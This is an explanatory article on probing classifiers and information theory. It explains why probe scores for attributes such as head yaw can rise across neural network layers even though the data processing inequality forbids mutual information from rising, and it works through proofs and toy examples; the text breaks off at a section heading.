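# Why attribute encoding can rise with depth in a neural network despite the data processing inequality

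## The puzzle of encoding that rises with depth

A deep neural network transforms an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, through a sequence of stages called layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list of numbers. This list is the layer's representation of the input. An attribute is any property of the input that someone might want to read from a representation, such as the yaw of a head (how far it turns left or right), a person's sex, a word's part of speech, or whether a statement is true.

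When a network is trained for one task, attributes that play no part in the task can often still be read from its representations. A face recognition network, for example, is trained to tell people apart, without labels for head pose. But yaw (how far the head is turned left or right) affects almost every pixel of a portrait, and training removes traces of it only to the extent that this helps identification. In *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019) studied two face recognition networks, both deep convolutional neural networks (DCNNs), a standard design for images. They found that the networks' representations encoded yaw, sex and age, even though the networks were trained only to identify people.

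A network computes each layer from the one before, so a later layer cannot contain information about the photograph that the earlier layer lacked. Yet Dhar and colleagues reported that one of their networks encoded yaw more strongly in a middle layer than in the preceding layer they measured, at 1.48 against 1.36 on their scale. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, had already described the same problem in image classifiers, where simple classifiers performed better on deeper layers although no layer could add information. They acknowledged that this seems contradictory at first. Whether it is a contradiction depends on what "encode" means, since the word can refer to at least two different quantities.

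### Probes

The usual way to find out whether an attribute is readable at some layer is to try to read it. A researcher freezes the trained network, runs a set of labelled inputs through it, stores the representations that one layer produces, and trains a separate predictor to recover the attribute from them. This predictor is a probe. Alain and Bengio, who gave probes their name, compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a machine: the probe has parameters of its own, but no training signal flows from it back into the network. Their probes were linear classifiers. Such a probe multiplies the representation $h$ by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each result, and converts the results into probabilities:

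$$\text{prediction} = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Training and scoring a probe at every layer gives a curve of probe scores against depth. Some researchers use small neural networks as probes, which can detect more complicated patterns than linear classifiers can. The probe family is the set of predictors the probe is chosen from, such as all linear classifiers.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a survey of the method in language processing, gives the example of a network that judges the sentiment of a text while a probe predicts part-of-speech tags from its intermediate layers. He points out that the probe's score depends on the probe, the data used to train and test it, the original network, and the data used to train that network. His example score of 87.8 means little without a baseline, such as the score from always guessing the most common tag or from probing a network with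 random weights, which often does surprisingly well. A high score also does not show that the network uses the attribute for its own task, because the probe and the network are trained separately, and a probe can succeed on a property that has no influence on the network's output.

### Entropy and mutual information

The claim that a later layer cannot contain more than an earlier one is about a different quantity, which comes from information theory. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, measured the uncertainty about a variable by its entropy. If an attribute $A$ takes the value $a$ with probability $p(a)$, its entropy is

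$$H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when logarithms are taken to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and eight equally likely values have an entropy of 3 bits. Unequal probabilities lower the entropy. Four equally likely letters have an entropy of 2 bits, but four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits. This is exactly the average number of binary digits used per letter when the four letters are encoded as 0, 10, 110 and 111, respectively.

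Natural logarithms give values in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Dhar and colleagues used a neural estimator that works with natural logarithms, so a value of 1.48 from it is about 2.1 bits. The choice of unit doesn't change which of two layers has the higher value.

Knowing a representation $R$ usually leaves some uncertainty about the attribute. The conditional entropy $H(A \mid R)$ is the average uncertainty that remains, and mutual information is the reduction:

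$$I(R;A) = H(A) - H(A \mid R)$$

Shannon introduced this difference as the rate at which a noisy channel transmits information; the name "mutual information" came later. Take a fair bit as the attribute and a copy of it as the representation. A perfect copy leaves no uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If chance flips 11% of the copies, the remaining uncertainty is

$$-(0.11\log_2 0.11 + 0.89\log_2 0.89) \approx 0.5 \text{ bit}$$

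and the mutual information is the other half bit. Other flip rates give figures that are harder to guess:

| Copies flipped | Copies that match the original | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 bit |
| 1% | 99% | 0.919 bit |
| 11% | 89% | about 0.5 bit |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 100% | 0% | 1 bit |

Shannon used the 1% case to warn against treating the share of correct symbols as information. A channel that carries 1,000 such bits a second and gets 1% of them wrong delivers 919 bits of information a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. At a flip rate of 50%, half the symbols are still correct, but the channel delivers no information, since the receiver would do equally well by tossing a coin. The bottom row matters more for neural networks. A copy that is always wrong carries the full bit, because anyone who knows the rule can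 flip it back. Mutual information depends on the joint distribution of the two variables across the whole population of inputs, not on how hard it is to decode one from the other.

It does have a ceiling. Remaining uncertainty cannot fall below zero, so a representation cannot have more mutual information with an attribute than the attribute's own entropy. For a yes-or-no attribute the limit is 1 bit, however many millions of numbers the layer contains; Alain and Bengio use the question of whether a photograph of the savannah contains a lion. If a researcher sorts yaw into eight equally common ranges, the limit is 3 bits. (This holds for attributes with separate values. For an angle measured with unlimited precision there is no such fixed ceiling, because each finer rounding adds entropy.)

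The theorem behind the puzzle is the data processing inequality. If one variable is produced by processing another, and the processing has no other access to the attribute, then the result has at most as much mutual information with the attribute as the original had. Xie's *Lecture 4*, a set of university notes on information theory, puts it as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". This holds however elaborate the processing is, even if it includes random noise. A reversible step leaves the mutual information unchanged.

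This means that the pixels of a photograph have at least as much mutual information with yaw as any later layer does. If we measured mutual information exactly, using everything each layer passes on, it could stay level or fall with depth but never rise. Published curves do rise, so they must show a different quantity, an inexact estimate of mutual information, or only part of what each layer passes on.

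### Predictability, and a message in cipher

A probe score measures predictability, which is how well a stated probe family, trained on stated data, predicts the attribute from a representation. The definition includes the probe family and the training data because both affect the score. A small neural network may predict an attribute that every linear classifier misses, and a probe trained on a million examples may succeed where the same probe fails with a thousand. Researchers express predictability in units that suit the attribute, such as percentage correct for sex or average error in degrees for yaw.

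Encryption is an extreme case of high mutual information with low predictability. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone who has intercepted an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would reveal those plans. But they are useless for predicting the plans if the interceptor has only ordinary computers and no key.

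They make the example exact with RSA, a cipher in which anyone may know the public key that encrypts a message, but only the recipient has the private key that decrypts it. Given the public key and enough time, an interceptor could encrypt every possible message and keep the one whose encrypted form matched the intercepted text. The plain and encrypted texts therefore determine each other, so they have identical mutual information with any attribute of the message, such as its topic. But a language-processing program guessing the topic will do well on the plain text and hardly better than chance on the encrypted text. Decryption makes the topic much easier to predict without adding any mutual information.

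The illustration works only if the message is hidden by computational difficulty alone, as it is in RSA with a known public key. It would fail if the sender combined each message with a secret random key of the same length and never reused that key. The encrypted text on its own would then be compatible with every message of that length, so its mutual information with the contents would be zero and even unlimited computing power would not help.

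Most cases are less extreme. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) adds the example of a text translated into a language with a very complex grammar, which makes prediction harder for the same family of predictors but not impossible. Alain and Bengio print a photograph of a lion beside the raw contents of an image file in hexadecimal. The digits contain at least as much information as the picture, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the picture. A representation in an early layer of a network is probably more like the page of digits than a cipher, because the attribute is present but spread over many numbers and takes some work to read.

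According to *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), the representations that the language model BERT computes from a sentence contain exactly the same information about any task as the sentence itself, but are much more useful to programs that take them as input. Mutual information alone therefore can't explain why people compute them.

### Three causes of a rising curve

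A measured curve can rise with depth because the probe is limited, the estimate is wrong, or the researchers measured only part of the layer. A toy network can illustrate all three. Suppose an early layer contains two independent fair bits, and the attribute is whether they differ. The next layer contains a single number, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Either layer fully determines the attribute, so each has 1 bit of mutual information with it and the true curve is flat.

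A linear classifier is a limited probe that adds up weighted values of the two bits, and no choice of weights classifies more than three of the four combinations correctly. At the next layer, the same kind of probe classifies all four correctly. Its accuracy rises from 75% to 100% while mutual information stays the same. The attribute has become easier for the probe to predict because the network has done a step of the computation that the probe could not do.

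Researchers who want mutual information itself, rather than a probe score, seldom know the probabilities in the formula, so they have to estimate it from samples. Xu and colleagues call this notoriously difficult for high-dimensional variables such as representations. Some estimators are unreliable from one sample to the next, and others systematically underestimate it. Suppose the true value is 1 bit at both layers of the toy network, but an estimator returns 0.6 bit for the early layer and 0.9 bit for the next. Both figures are correct as lower bounds, but the rise between them is an artefact of the estimator.

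Measuring only part of a layer can produce a rise even with a perfect probe and a perfect estimate. The first of the two bits in the early layer has no mutual information with the attribute on its own, since the second bit is equally likely to match it or differ from it. The next layer has 1 bit of mutual information. Mutual information with the attribute does rise from the first measurement to the second, but the theorem still holds because the next layer also drew on the bit that the researcher left out. The data processing inequality compares full layer states, meaning everything a layer passes on, from which all later layers are computed. A single token position in a language model is only a partial state, as is a sample of channels in an image network (a channel is one of the grids of numbers that make up a layer).

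Whether a shortfall in measured information counts as a limit of the probe or an error in the estimate depends partly on what the researchers claim to measure. Dhar and colleagues measured what they call expressivity by training a small second network with two hidden layers, whose output approximates a lower bound on mutual information. The gap between this number and the true mutual information is an error if expressivity is read as mutual information, but not if it is read as a measure of what a network of that size can extract. Dhar and colleagues leaned towards the second reading when they discussed the data processing inequality, writing that their measure concerns predictability more than information content in the theoretical sense.

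That reply overlooks the fact that both layers were only partly measured. To limit computation, they sampled 11 of the 1,024 channels in the earlier layer and 42 of the 2,048 in the later one. Both layers also lie inside residual blocks, which are groups of layers with a side path that carries the block's input around them and adds it back at the end. Even a complete record of the earlier layer would therefore have missed any information carried by the side path. The later sample could include yaw information from the earlier layer's unmeasured channels and from the side path, so its reading could be higher even if the full layer state had lost some yaw information between the two layers.

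## What the data processing inequality proves about a network

The data processing inequality applies to a network because each layer takes its input only from the layer before it. Let $A$ be the attribute, $X$ the input, and $L_1, L_2, \dots, L_m$ the full layer states in order. These variables form a Markov chain:

$$A \to X \to L_1 \to L_2 \to \dots \to L_m$$

In a Markov chain, each variable depends on the earlier ones only through the one immediately before it. Someone who knows the exact value of $L_1$ learns nothing more about $A$ from seeing $L_2$, because they can compute $L_2$ from $L_1$.

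The arrow from $A$ to $X$ requires only that the network receives the input and has no other access to the attribute, so the attribute need not cause the input. The yaw of a head helps cause the pixels of a photograph, but the sentiment of a sentence is more naturally a consequence of its words. The direction makes no difference, because a Markov chain read backwards is still a Markov chain, as Blackwell (1951) showed with a short proof in *Comparison of Experiments*.

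For this chain the data processing inequality gives an ordering of the layers, which Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, sets out for networks trained to classify:

$$I(A;X) \ge I(A;L_1) \ge I(A;L_2) \ge \dots \ge I(A;L_m)$$

Each $L$ here is an entire layer, treated as a single random variable. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, call this treatment their first important insight. The inequality gives no such ordering for individual neurons.

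### The proof

The proof uses conditional mutual information, which is the average amount that one variable adds about the attribute for someone who already knows another:

$$I(A;L_2 \mid L_1) = H(A \mid L_1) - H(A \mid L_1, L_2)$$

By the chain rule, the information that two layers jointly hold about $A$ equals the information in one of them plus whatever the other adds. Either layer can come first, so there are two ways to expand the same quantity:

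$$I(A;L_1,L_2) = I(A;L_1) + I(A;L_2 \mid L_1)$$

$$I(A;L_1,L_2) = I(A;L_2) + I(A;L_1 \mid L_2)$$

Since $L_2$ adds nothing once $L_1$ is known, $I(A;L_2 \mid L_1)$ is zero. Setting the two expansions equal then gives

$$I(A;L_1) = I(A;L_2) + I(A;L_1 \mid L_2)$$

The last term cannot be negative, because extra knowledge never increases uncertainty on average. So $I(A;L_1)$ is at least as large as $I(A;L_2)$, and the same argument applies to every pair of adjacent layers. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes chapter *Information measures* proves the theorem the same way.

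The theorem constrains only average uncertainty, so for some inputs a deeper layer can leave less uncertainty about the attribute than an earlier one. The notes give the example of a variable that equals 1 if at least one of two independent fair bits is 1. It equals 1 three quarters of the time, so its entropy is about 0.81 bit. Suppose that this variable is the attribute, that $L_1$ stores one of the two bits, and that $L_2$ stores nothing. When the stored bit is 0, the attribute depends entirely on the other bit, so $L_1$ leaves 1 bit of uncertainty while $L_2$ leaves only 0.81. Uncertainty therefore falls between the layers for half of the inputs. When the stored bit is 1, $L_1$ leaves no uncertainty and $L_2$ again leaves 0.81 bit. Averaged over all inputs, uncertainty rises from 0.5 to 0.81 bit, which is consistent with the theorem.

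### When a layer loses nothing

The proof also shows that the network loses exactly $I(A;L_1 \mid L_2)$ between $L_1$ and $L_2$, which is the information about $A$ that $L_1$ would still add if $L_2$ were already known. The two layers have equal mutual information with the attribute exactly when this term is zero, and statisticians then call $L_2$ a sufficient statistic for $A$. Xie presents this as the encouraging side of the theorem, since a step can discard information and still keep everything relevant to the attribute.

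The task that Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby gave their networks shows how much a layer could discard without losing information about the label. Each input consisted of 12 binary numbers representing 12 points on a sphere, which makes 4,096 equally likely patterns, or 12 bits of entropy. The probability of each label did not depend on how the sphere was rotated, so the patterns fell into 64 groups, each with a single set of label probabilities. The input had about 0.99 bit of mutual information with the label. A layer that recorded only the group would hold at most 6 bits but keep all of the information about the label. It would, however, lose information about any attribute that depends on the sphere's orientation. Each attribute therefore has its own curve, because a layer can lose information about one attribute while preserving all of it about another.

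An invertible layer, such as multiplication by an invertible matrix, loses no information about any attribute. If $L_2$ determines $L_1$, then $L_1$ adds nothing once $L_2$ is known, so the loss term is zero for every $A$. Many networks also use a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. A ReLU isn't invertible in general, since −3 and −5 both become 0. It still loses nothing if inputs that differed before it still differ after it, and two different photographs are unlikely to become identical in a layer of thousands of numbers.

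Geiger applies this to a finite dataset. Most networks give a different representation to every different input, so if we treat the dataset as the whole population, every layer has exactly as much mutual information with the attribute as the input has. The true curve is then flat, and its flatness has little to do with how well the layers are organized. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby point out that randomly reshuffling a finite set of input patterns also leaves mutual information unchanged, so for labels that follow a fixed rule, mutual information is the same whether the rule is simple or extremely complicated.

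### The best possible predictor

Researchers usually care about how well they can predict an attribute, and a version of the theorem for prediction comes from Blackwell's comparison of experiments. An experiment here is a set of probability distributions over outcomes, one for each possible state of the world. A statistician sees an outcome, chooses an action, and suffers a loss that depends on the action and the true state. Blackwell counts one experiment as more informative than another if, in every such decision problem, the statistician can achieve with the first any expected losses achievable with the second.

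He then proved that one experiment is more informative than another whenever the other's outcomes can be simulated from its own by a procedure that may be random but doesn't use the true state. In a network, the attribute's value is the state of the world, and a layer's representation is the outcome of an experiment. Running the network forward from an earlier layer simulates a later one, so the earlier layer is at least as good in every decision problem.

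Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, state the result in a form that is closer to probing. For a loss function $\ell$, let

$$R_\ell(A \mid L) = \inf_{\psi} \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(A, \psi(L))\right]$$

be the lowest expected loss that any prediction rule $\psi$ can achieve from the representation $L$. Then

$$R_\ell(A \mid L_2) \ge R_\ell(A \mid L_1)$$

The proof is simple when the layer is a fixed function $f$, so that $L_2 = f(L_1)$. Someone who has only $L_1$ can apply $f$ and then use the best rule for $L_2$, which gives the same predictions and the same loss. The best rule for $L_1$ is therefore at least as good as the best rule for $L_2$.

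The inequality holds for every loss function. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the lowest achievable error rate in predicting a person's sex cannot fall with depth. If the loss is the squared error in degrees, the lowest achievable loss in predicting yaw cannot fall either. Logarithmic loss penalizes a predictor more the less probability it gave to the true answer. Its lowest achievable value is the conditional entropy $H(A \mid L)$, so the result is the ordinary inequality for mutual information, as Xu and Raginsky note.

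All this assumes a predictor that can use any function and has access to the true joint distribution of the attribute and the representation. Real probes meet neither condition. The proof depends on the predictor being able to run the next layer before predicting, which a probe from a limited family, such as linear classifiers, usually can't do.

van Rooyen (2026), in *Beyond Blackwell*, works out when the guarantee survives restrictions on the predictor. It does so if, for every rule permitted on the later layer, the combination of running the layer and then applying that rule is permitted on the earlier one. A requirement that decisions be statistically independent of an applicant's gender passes this test, because it concerns the decisions and not the way the predictor reaches them. The set of linear classifiers generally fails it, since a nonlinear layer followed by a linear classifier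 is not usually a linear classifier of the earlier layer. Van Rooyen leaves computational limits to future work.

Knowing the true distribution matters even for a predictor that can use any function. Suppose that an early layer contains 20 independent fair bits, that the attribute is whether the number of ones is odd, and that the next layer contains the answer as a single bit. A predictor built from the true distribution makes no errors at either layer. A lookup table can also represent any function of either layer, but its entries have to be filled in from training examples. The table for the early layer has 1,048,576 entries, and 1,000 examples fill in fewer than 0.1% of them, so it will do barely better than chance on new inputs. The table for the next layer has two entries, and a handful of examples is enough to fill them in.

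A successful probe does provide solid evidence about earlier layers, however. The probe's prediction is one more step of processing, so it belongs at the end of the chain, and it cannot have more mutual information with the attribute than any layer before it. Suppose a probe on the twentieth layer names the right one of eight equally common yaw ranges for 90% of the population of inputs. By Fano's inequality, a standard result that links error rates to information, its predictions must have at least

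$$3 - \left(-0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9\right) - 0.1\log_2 7 \approx 2.25 \text{ bits}$$

of mutual information with yaw range, out of a possible 3. Every one of the first twenty layers must then have at least 2.25 bits, even if the same kind of probe does badly on most of them. Geiger argues in the same way from a network's own output, since accurate classification requires high mutual information with the label in every layer. The reverse does not hold. A layer may have all the available information about the label while the rest of the network fails to extract it.

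### What counts as a full layer state

We can check whether a measurement covers the full layer state by tracing every path from the input to the later layers. If every path passes through the measured activations, they are a full layer state; otherwise, they are a partial state.

Residual connections, the side paths in residual blocks, look like a path of this kind. *Deep Learning in Electron Microscopy* (2020), a review, gives the formula for a residual layer as

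$$x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l, w_l)$$

where $x_l$ is the state at depth $l$, $f_l$ is the function that the layer has learned, and $w_l$ is its set of weights. Everything on the right-hand side comes from $x_l$ and fixed weights, so $x_l$ determines $x_{l+1}$ and the chain is unbroken. *Rethinking skip connection model as a learnable Markov chain* (2022) models networks with these connections as Markov chains for this reason.

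In a network with skip connections, the states after each addition form a Markov chain. The output of a bypassed layer belongs to that chain only if we record it together with the value that the bypass is carrying. *Learning to compress and search visual data in large-scale systems* (2019) appears to disagree, but only about where to measure. It states that sending the output of layer $l-1$ directly to layer $l+1$ relaxes the Markov assumption, because layer $l+1$ then depends on more than the layer just before it.

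In a network with long skip connections, a single layer's output can lack information that later layers use. A U-Net, for example, is an image network that shrinks a picture through one series of layers and enlarges it through another, with connections that carry the output of early layers directly to late ones. A measurement at the narrow middle misses everything on those connections. *Analysis of Information Flow Through U-Nets* (2021) predicted that some of the inequalities between layers would fail in such a network, and its experiments confirmed this. The theorem still applies if the state at the middle includes every early output that a later layer has yet to use.

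Measuring a summary of a layer causes the same problem. The summary might average each channel over the whole picture, or round each activation to one of a few values. Geiger points out that with rounding, each rounded layer comes from its own full layer, but the rounded version of one layer need not determine the rounded version of the next. Activations of 0.51 and 0.99 may both round to 1 at the first layer, but the next layer can still produce different outputs for them because it receives the original numbers.

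### Noise, outside inputs and training

A network that randomly switches off units or adds random numbers to its activations still forms a chain if the noise is independent of the attribute and of everything earlier. Such noise cannot add information about the attribute. If a layer consists of a single bit and the network flips it with probability $\delta$, its mutual information with any attribute falls to at most $(1-2\delta)^2$ of its previous value, a factor given by MIT OpenCourseWare for this channel. With 11% flips, the limit is about 61%. Shannon's noisy copy of a fair bit is within this limit, since it keeps about half of the original one bit of information.

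But the noise has to be fresh at each layer. Suppose one layer combines the attribute, a fair bit, with a random key bit by exclusive or, which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. The result has no mutual information with the attribute. If a later layer receives the same key again, it can recover the attribute. The key is then part of the state, so a researcher has to record it along with the scrambled bit.

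An input that arrives partway through the network has a similar effect. A network might take in a photograph at its first layer and a caption at its tenth. If the caption describes the person as shown in profile, the tenth layer can have more mutual information with yaw than the ninth. To restore the chain, we can treat the photograph and caption together as $X$ and count the caption as part of every state before the tenth layer.

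The theorem also applies only to layers within one network with fixed weights. Training uses labels to change the weights. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby report that mutual information between their layers and the label increased rapidly early in training. This is compatible with the inequality because the fifth layer before training and the fifth layer afterwards are different functions of the input, and neither is computed from the other. For the same reason, the inequality does not rank layers from two separately trained networks. It still implies that the mutual information between $A$ and any layer of a network that receives only $X$ cannot exceed $I(A;X)$.

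### A real rise at one position

Researchers can easily measure part of a language model's state because the model keeps a separate list of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word). They often probe only one token's position, which can receive information from elsewhere in the sentence.

Take a test set of two-word sentences such as "dogs bark" and "dogs barks". Let $x_1$ be 1 if the noun is plural and $x_2$ be 1 if the verb is plural, and suppose that whoever made the sentences chose each by a separate toss of a fair coin. The attribute $A$ is 1 if noun and verb disagree in number, so it is the exclusive or of the two bits:

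$$A = x_1 \oplus x_2$$

Suppose position 1 starts with $x_1$ and position 2 with $x_2$. As with the two bits in the toy network, neither position alone has any mutual information with $A$, but the two together have 1 bit.

Now a layer copies the noun's bit to position 2 and writes the exclusive or of the noun's and verb's bits there. Position 1 doesn't change.

| What the researcher reads | Information about agreement, $A$ | Information about the verb's number, $x_2$ |
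|---|---|---|
| Position 2, before the layer | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Position 2, after the layer | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Both positions, before the layer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Both positions, after the layer | 1 bit | 1 bit |

At position 2, mutual information with agreement rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the full state has 1 bit throughout, as the data processing inequality allows.

The same step removes the verb's number from position 2, whose new value is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the verb is singular or plural. This information is still in the network, because the exclusive or of the two positions recovers $x_2$, so the layer is invertible. A researcher who probed only position 2 would see one attribute appear and another vanish, even though the layer loses no information.

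A layer that only reorders the channels of an image network is invertible, so it loses no information. But a researcher who always reads channels 1 to 10 will find yaw easier or harder to read after that layer, depending on which channels have moved into that range.

Such a reading can rise only so far. Position 2 after the layer is computed from both positions before it, so it cannot have more mutual information with $A$ than the two had together, and no position at any depth can have more than the whole sentence. Some rise is also unavoidable when a position takes in something new. By a converse to Blackwell's theorem, if a position's new reading cannot be simulated from its old one, the new reading does better in at least one decision problem about the input. Blackwell proved this converse for problems with two possible states of the world, Sherman and Stein proved it for any experiments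 with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) removed that restriction.

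## Why a probe's score can rise when mutual information cannot

A probe's score can rise with depth even when a researcher records the full layer state. The score is the mutual information minus the part the probe fails to use, and this unused part can shrink from one layer to the next although mutual information can't grow.

The relationship is exact if researchers score the probe by logarithmic loss. Let $q(a \mid l)$ be the probability that a probe $q$ gives to the value $a$ after reading the representation $l$, and let $p(a \mid l)$ be the true probability. When the attribute turns out to be $a$, the probe's loss is $-\log q(a \mid l)$. Multiplying and dividing by the true probability inside the logarithm splits the expected loss into two terms:

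$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(A \mid L)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log p(A \mid L)] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(A \mid L)}{q(A \mid L)}\right]$$

The first term on the right is the conditional entropy $H(A \mid L)$. The other term is an average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$G(q) = \mathbb{E}_{L}\left[\sum_a p(a \mid L)\log\frac{p(a \mid L)}{q(a \mid L)}\right]$$

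This quantity is the probe gap. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the probe gives the true probabilities for every representation that occurs. Subtracting the expected loss from $H(A)$ then gives

$$H(A) - \mathbb{E}[-\log q(A \mid L)] = I(A;L) - G(q)$$

The left-hand side is the probe's score, the amount by which the probe's loss is below that of a predictor that uses only the frequency of each attribute value.

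Underconfident and overconfident predictions both widen the gap. Suppose that for some representation the true probability that a person is female is 90%. A probe that predicts 60% has a divergence of about 0.33 bit, and one that predicts 99% has a divergence of about 0.21 bit. Both probes favour the more likely answer, so neither error affects their accuracy.

For a probe $q_1$ on one layer and a probe $q_2$ on the next, the change in score is

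$$\left[G(q_1) - G(q_2)\right] - \left[I(A;L_1) - I(A;L_2)\right]$$

The score rises whenever the gap shrinks by more than mutual information falls. If mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0.8 while the gap falls from 0.7 to 0.2, the score doubles from 0.3 to 0.6.

### V-information

The gap depends on which probe the researcher happens to have trained. To remove this dependence, Xu and colleagues define a quantity using the best probe in a family $\mathcal{V}$. They start with the lowest expected loss that the family can achieve, with and without the representation:

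$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid L) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log q(A \mid L)]$$

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\log q(A \mid \varnothing)]$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ means that the probe receives no representation and has to give the same probabilities every time. V-information is the reduction in loss that the representation makes possible:

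$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(L \to A) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid L)$$

The family must satisfy a condition called optional ignorance. If a probe in the family outputs some set of probabilities for any input, the family must also contain a probe that outputs those probabilities for every input, including $\varnothing$. Linear classifiers meet this condition because setting all the weights to zero leaves only the added constants, which don't depend on the input. The condition ensures that V-information is never negative, since the family always contains a probe that ignores a representation that doesn't help.

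Those constants can also match the overall frequency of each attribute value as closely as one likes, so for linear classifiers $H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid \varnothing)$ equals $H(A)$. The identity for a single probe then becomes

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(L \to A) = I(A;L) - \inf_{q \in \mathcal{V}} G(q)$$

If the family contains every possible probe, it contains the one that gives the true probabilities. The smallest gap is then zero, and V-information equals mutual information.

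For a continuous attribute, Xu and colleagues consider probes that predict a normal distribution with a fixed variance of 1/2 and a mean that is a linear function of the representation. V-information then equals the attribute's variance times $R^2$, the share of that variance that linear regression explains. This can exceed mutual information. If yaw has a standard deviation of 30 degrees and $R^2$ is 0.5, V-information is 450 nats, while mutual information is only about 0.35 nat if yaw and the representation are jointly normal. V-information is so large because a normal distribution with variance 1/2 fits yaw very badly without the representation, which puts $H_{\mathcal{V}}(A \mid \varnothing)$ far above the true entropy. That term is the same for every layer, so it does not affect comparisons between layers.

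Unlike mutual information, V-information also depends on direction, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out. The amount of information linear predictors can use to predict an attribute from a representation generally differs from the amount they can use to predict the representation from the attribute.

Xu and colleagues used three datasets from fairness research to test how much the choice of family matters. In this field, engineers train representations to hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from an opposing neural network. The representations hid the attribute well from the type of network used in training, but other types generally extracted more information about it.

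### A network with a rise and a fall

A small change to the toy network produces a curve that rises and then falls. The input is again two independent fair bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the attribute $A$ is 1 if they differ. Layer 1 has two ReLU units:

$$h_1 = \text{relu}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{relu}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$$

Layer 2 passes on only $h_2$.

| Input bits | Probability | $A$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ |
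|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The input and layer 1 both determine $A$, so each has 1 bit of mutual information with it. At layer 2, $h_2$ is 1 a quarter of the time, and in those cases $A$ is always 0. The rest of the time, $A$ is 1 in two of three equally likely cases, which leaves about 0.918 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is $0.75 \times 0.918 \approx 0.689$ bit, so the mutual information is 0.311 bit.

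Now take linear classifiers as the probe family. For a yes-or-no attribute, such a probe computes the log-odds that $A$ is 1, which on the input are

$$z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$$

The values of $z$ for the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) add up to $w_1 + w_2 + 2b$, and so do the values for (0, 1) and (1, 0). The average log-odds are therefore the same whether $A$ is 0 or 1. The loss is $\log(1+e^{z})$ when $A$ is 0 and $\log(1+e^{-z})$ when $A$ is 1. Both functions are convex (they curve upwards), so replacing each $z$ with this shared average cannot increase the average loss. But a probe with the same log-odds everywhere ignores its input, and its lowest possible loss is 1 bit, which it gets by always predicting 50%. Linear V-information at the input is therefore $1 - 1 = 0$, and the smallest probe gap is the full 1 bit.

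A linear classifier can reach 75% accuracy on the same input and still score below zero. A probe with $z = 2(x_1 + x_2) - 1$ is right about three of the four inputs, but on the fourth, (1, 1), it gives about 95% probability to the wrong answer. Its average loss is 1.44 bits, so it scores −0.44 bit, worse than guessing 50% every time. Any linear probe that gets three inputs right must be overconfident about the fourth in this way.

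At layer 1, a probe can use the log-odds

$$z = d\,(2h_1 - 4h_2 - 1)$$

which equal $d$ when $A$ is 1 and $-d$ when $A$ is 0. It classifies every input correctly, with a loss of $\log_2(1+e^{-d})$ bits. The loss is 0.45 bit for $d = 1$ and less than 0.01 bit for $d = 5$, and it approaches zero as the weights grow. Linear V-information is therefore 1 bit.

At layer 2, a linear probe reads a single number, $h_2$, which takes only two values. With one weight and one constant, the probe can assign $A = 1$ a probability of 2/3 when $h_2$ is 0 and a probability as close to zero as desired when $h_2$ is 1. The smallest gap is therefore zero, and V-information equals the mutual information of 0.311 bit. The best accuracy is 75%, because the probe still gets the input (0, 0) wrong.

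Suppose instead that layer 2 passed on only $h_1$, the sum of the two bits. This sum still determines $A$, so mutual information would stay at 1 bit. But any linear function of $h_1$ is also a linear function of the input bits, so linear V-information would fall back to zero.

| Stage | Mutual information | Smallest gap for a linear probe | Linear V-information | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
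| Input | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 75% |
| Layer 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 100% |
| Layer 2, passing on $h_2$ | 0.311 bit | 0 bits | 0.311 bit | 75% |
| Layer 2, passing on $h_1$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits | 75% |

A falling score is therefore as unreliable a guide to mutual information as a rising one. The two versions of layer 2 have the same linear accuracy, but one has lost more than two thirds of the information and the other none. V-information is even higher for the version that lost information.

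### When the score can no longer rise

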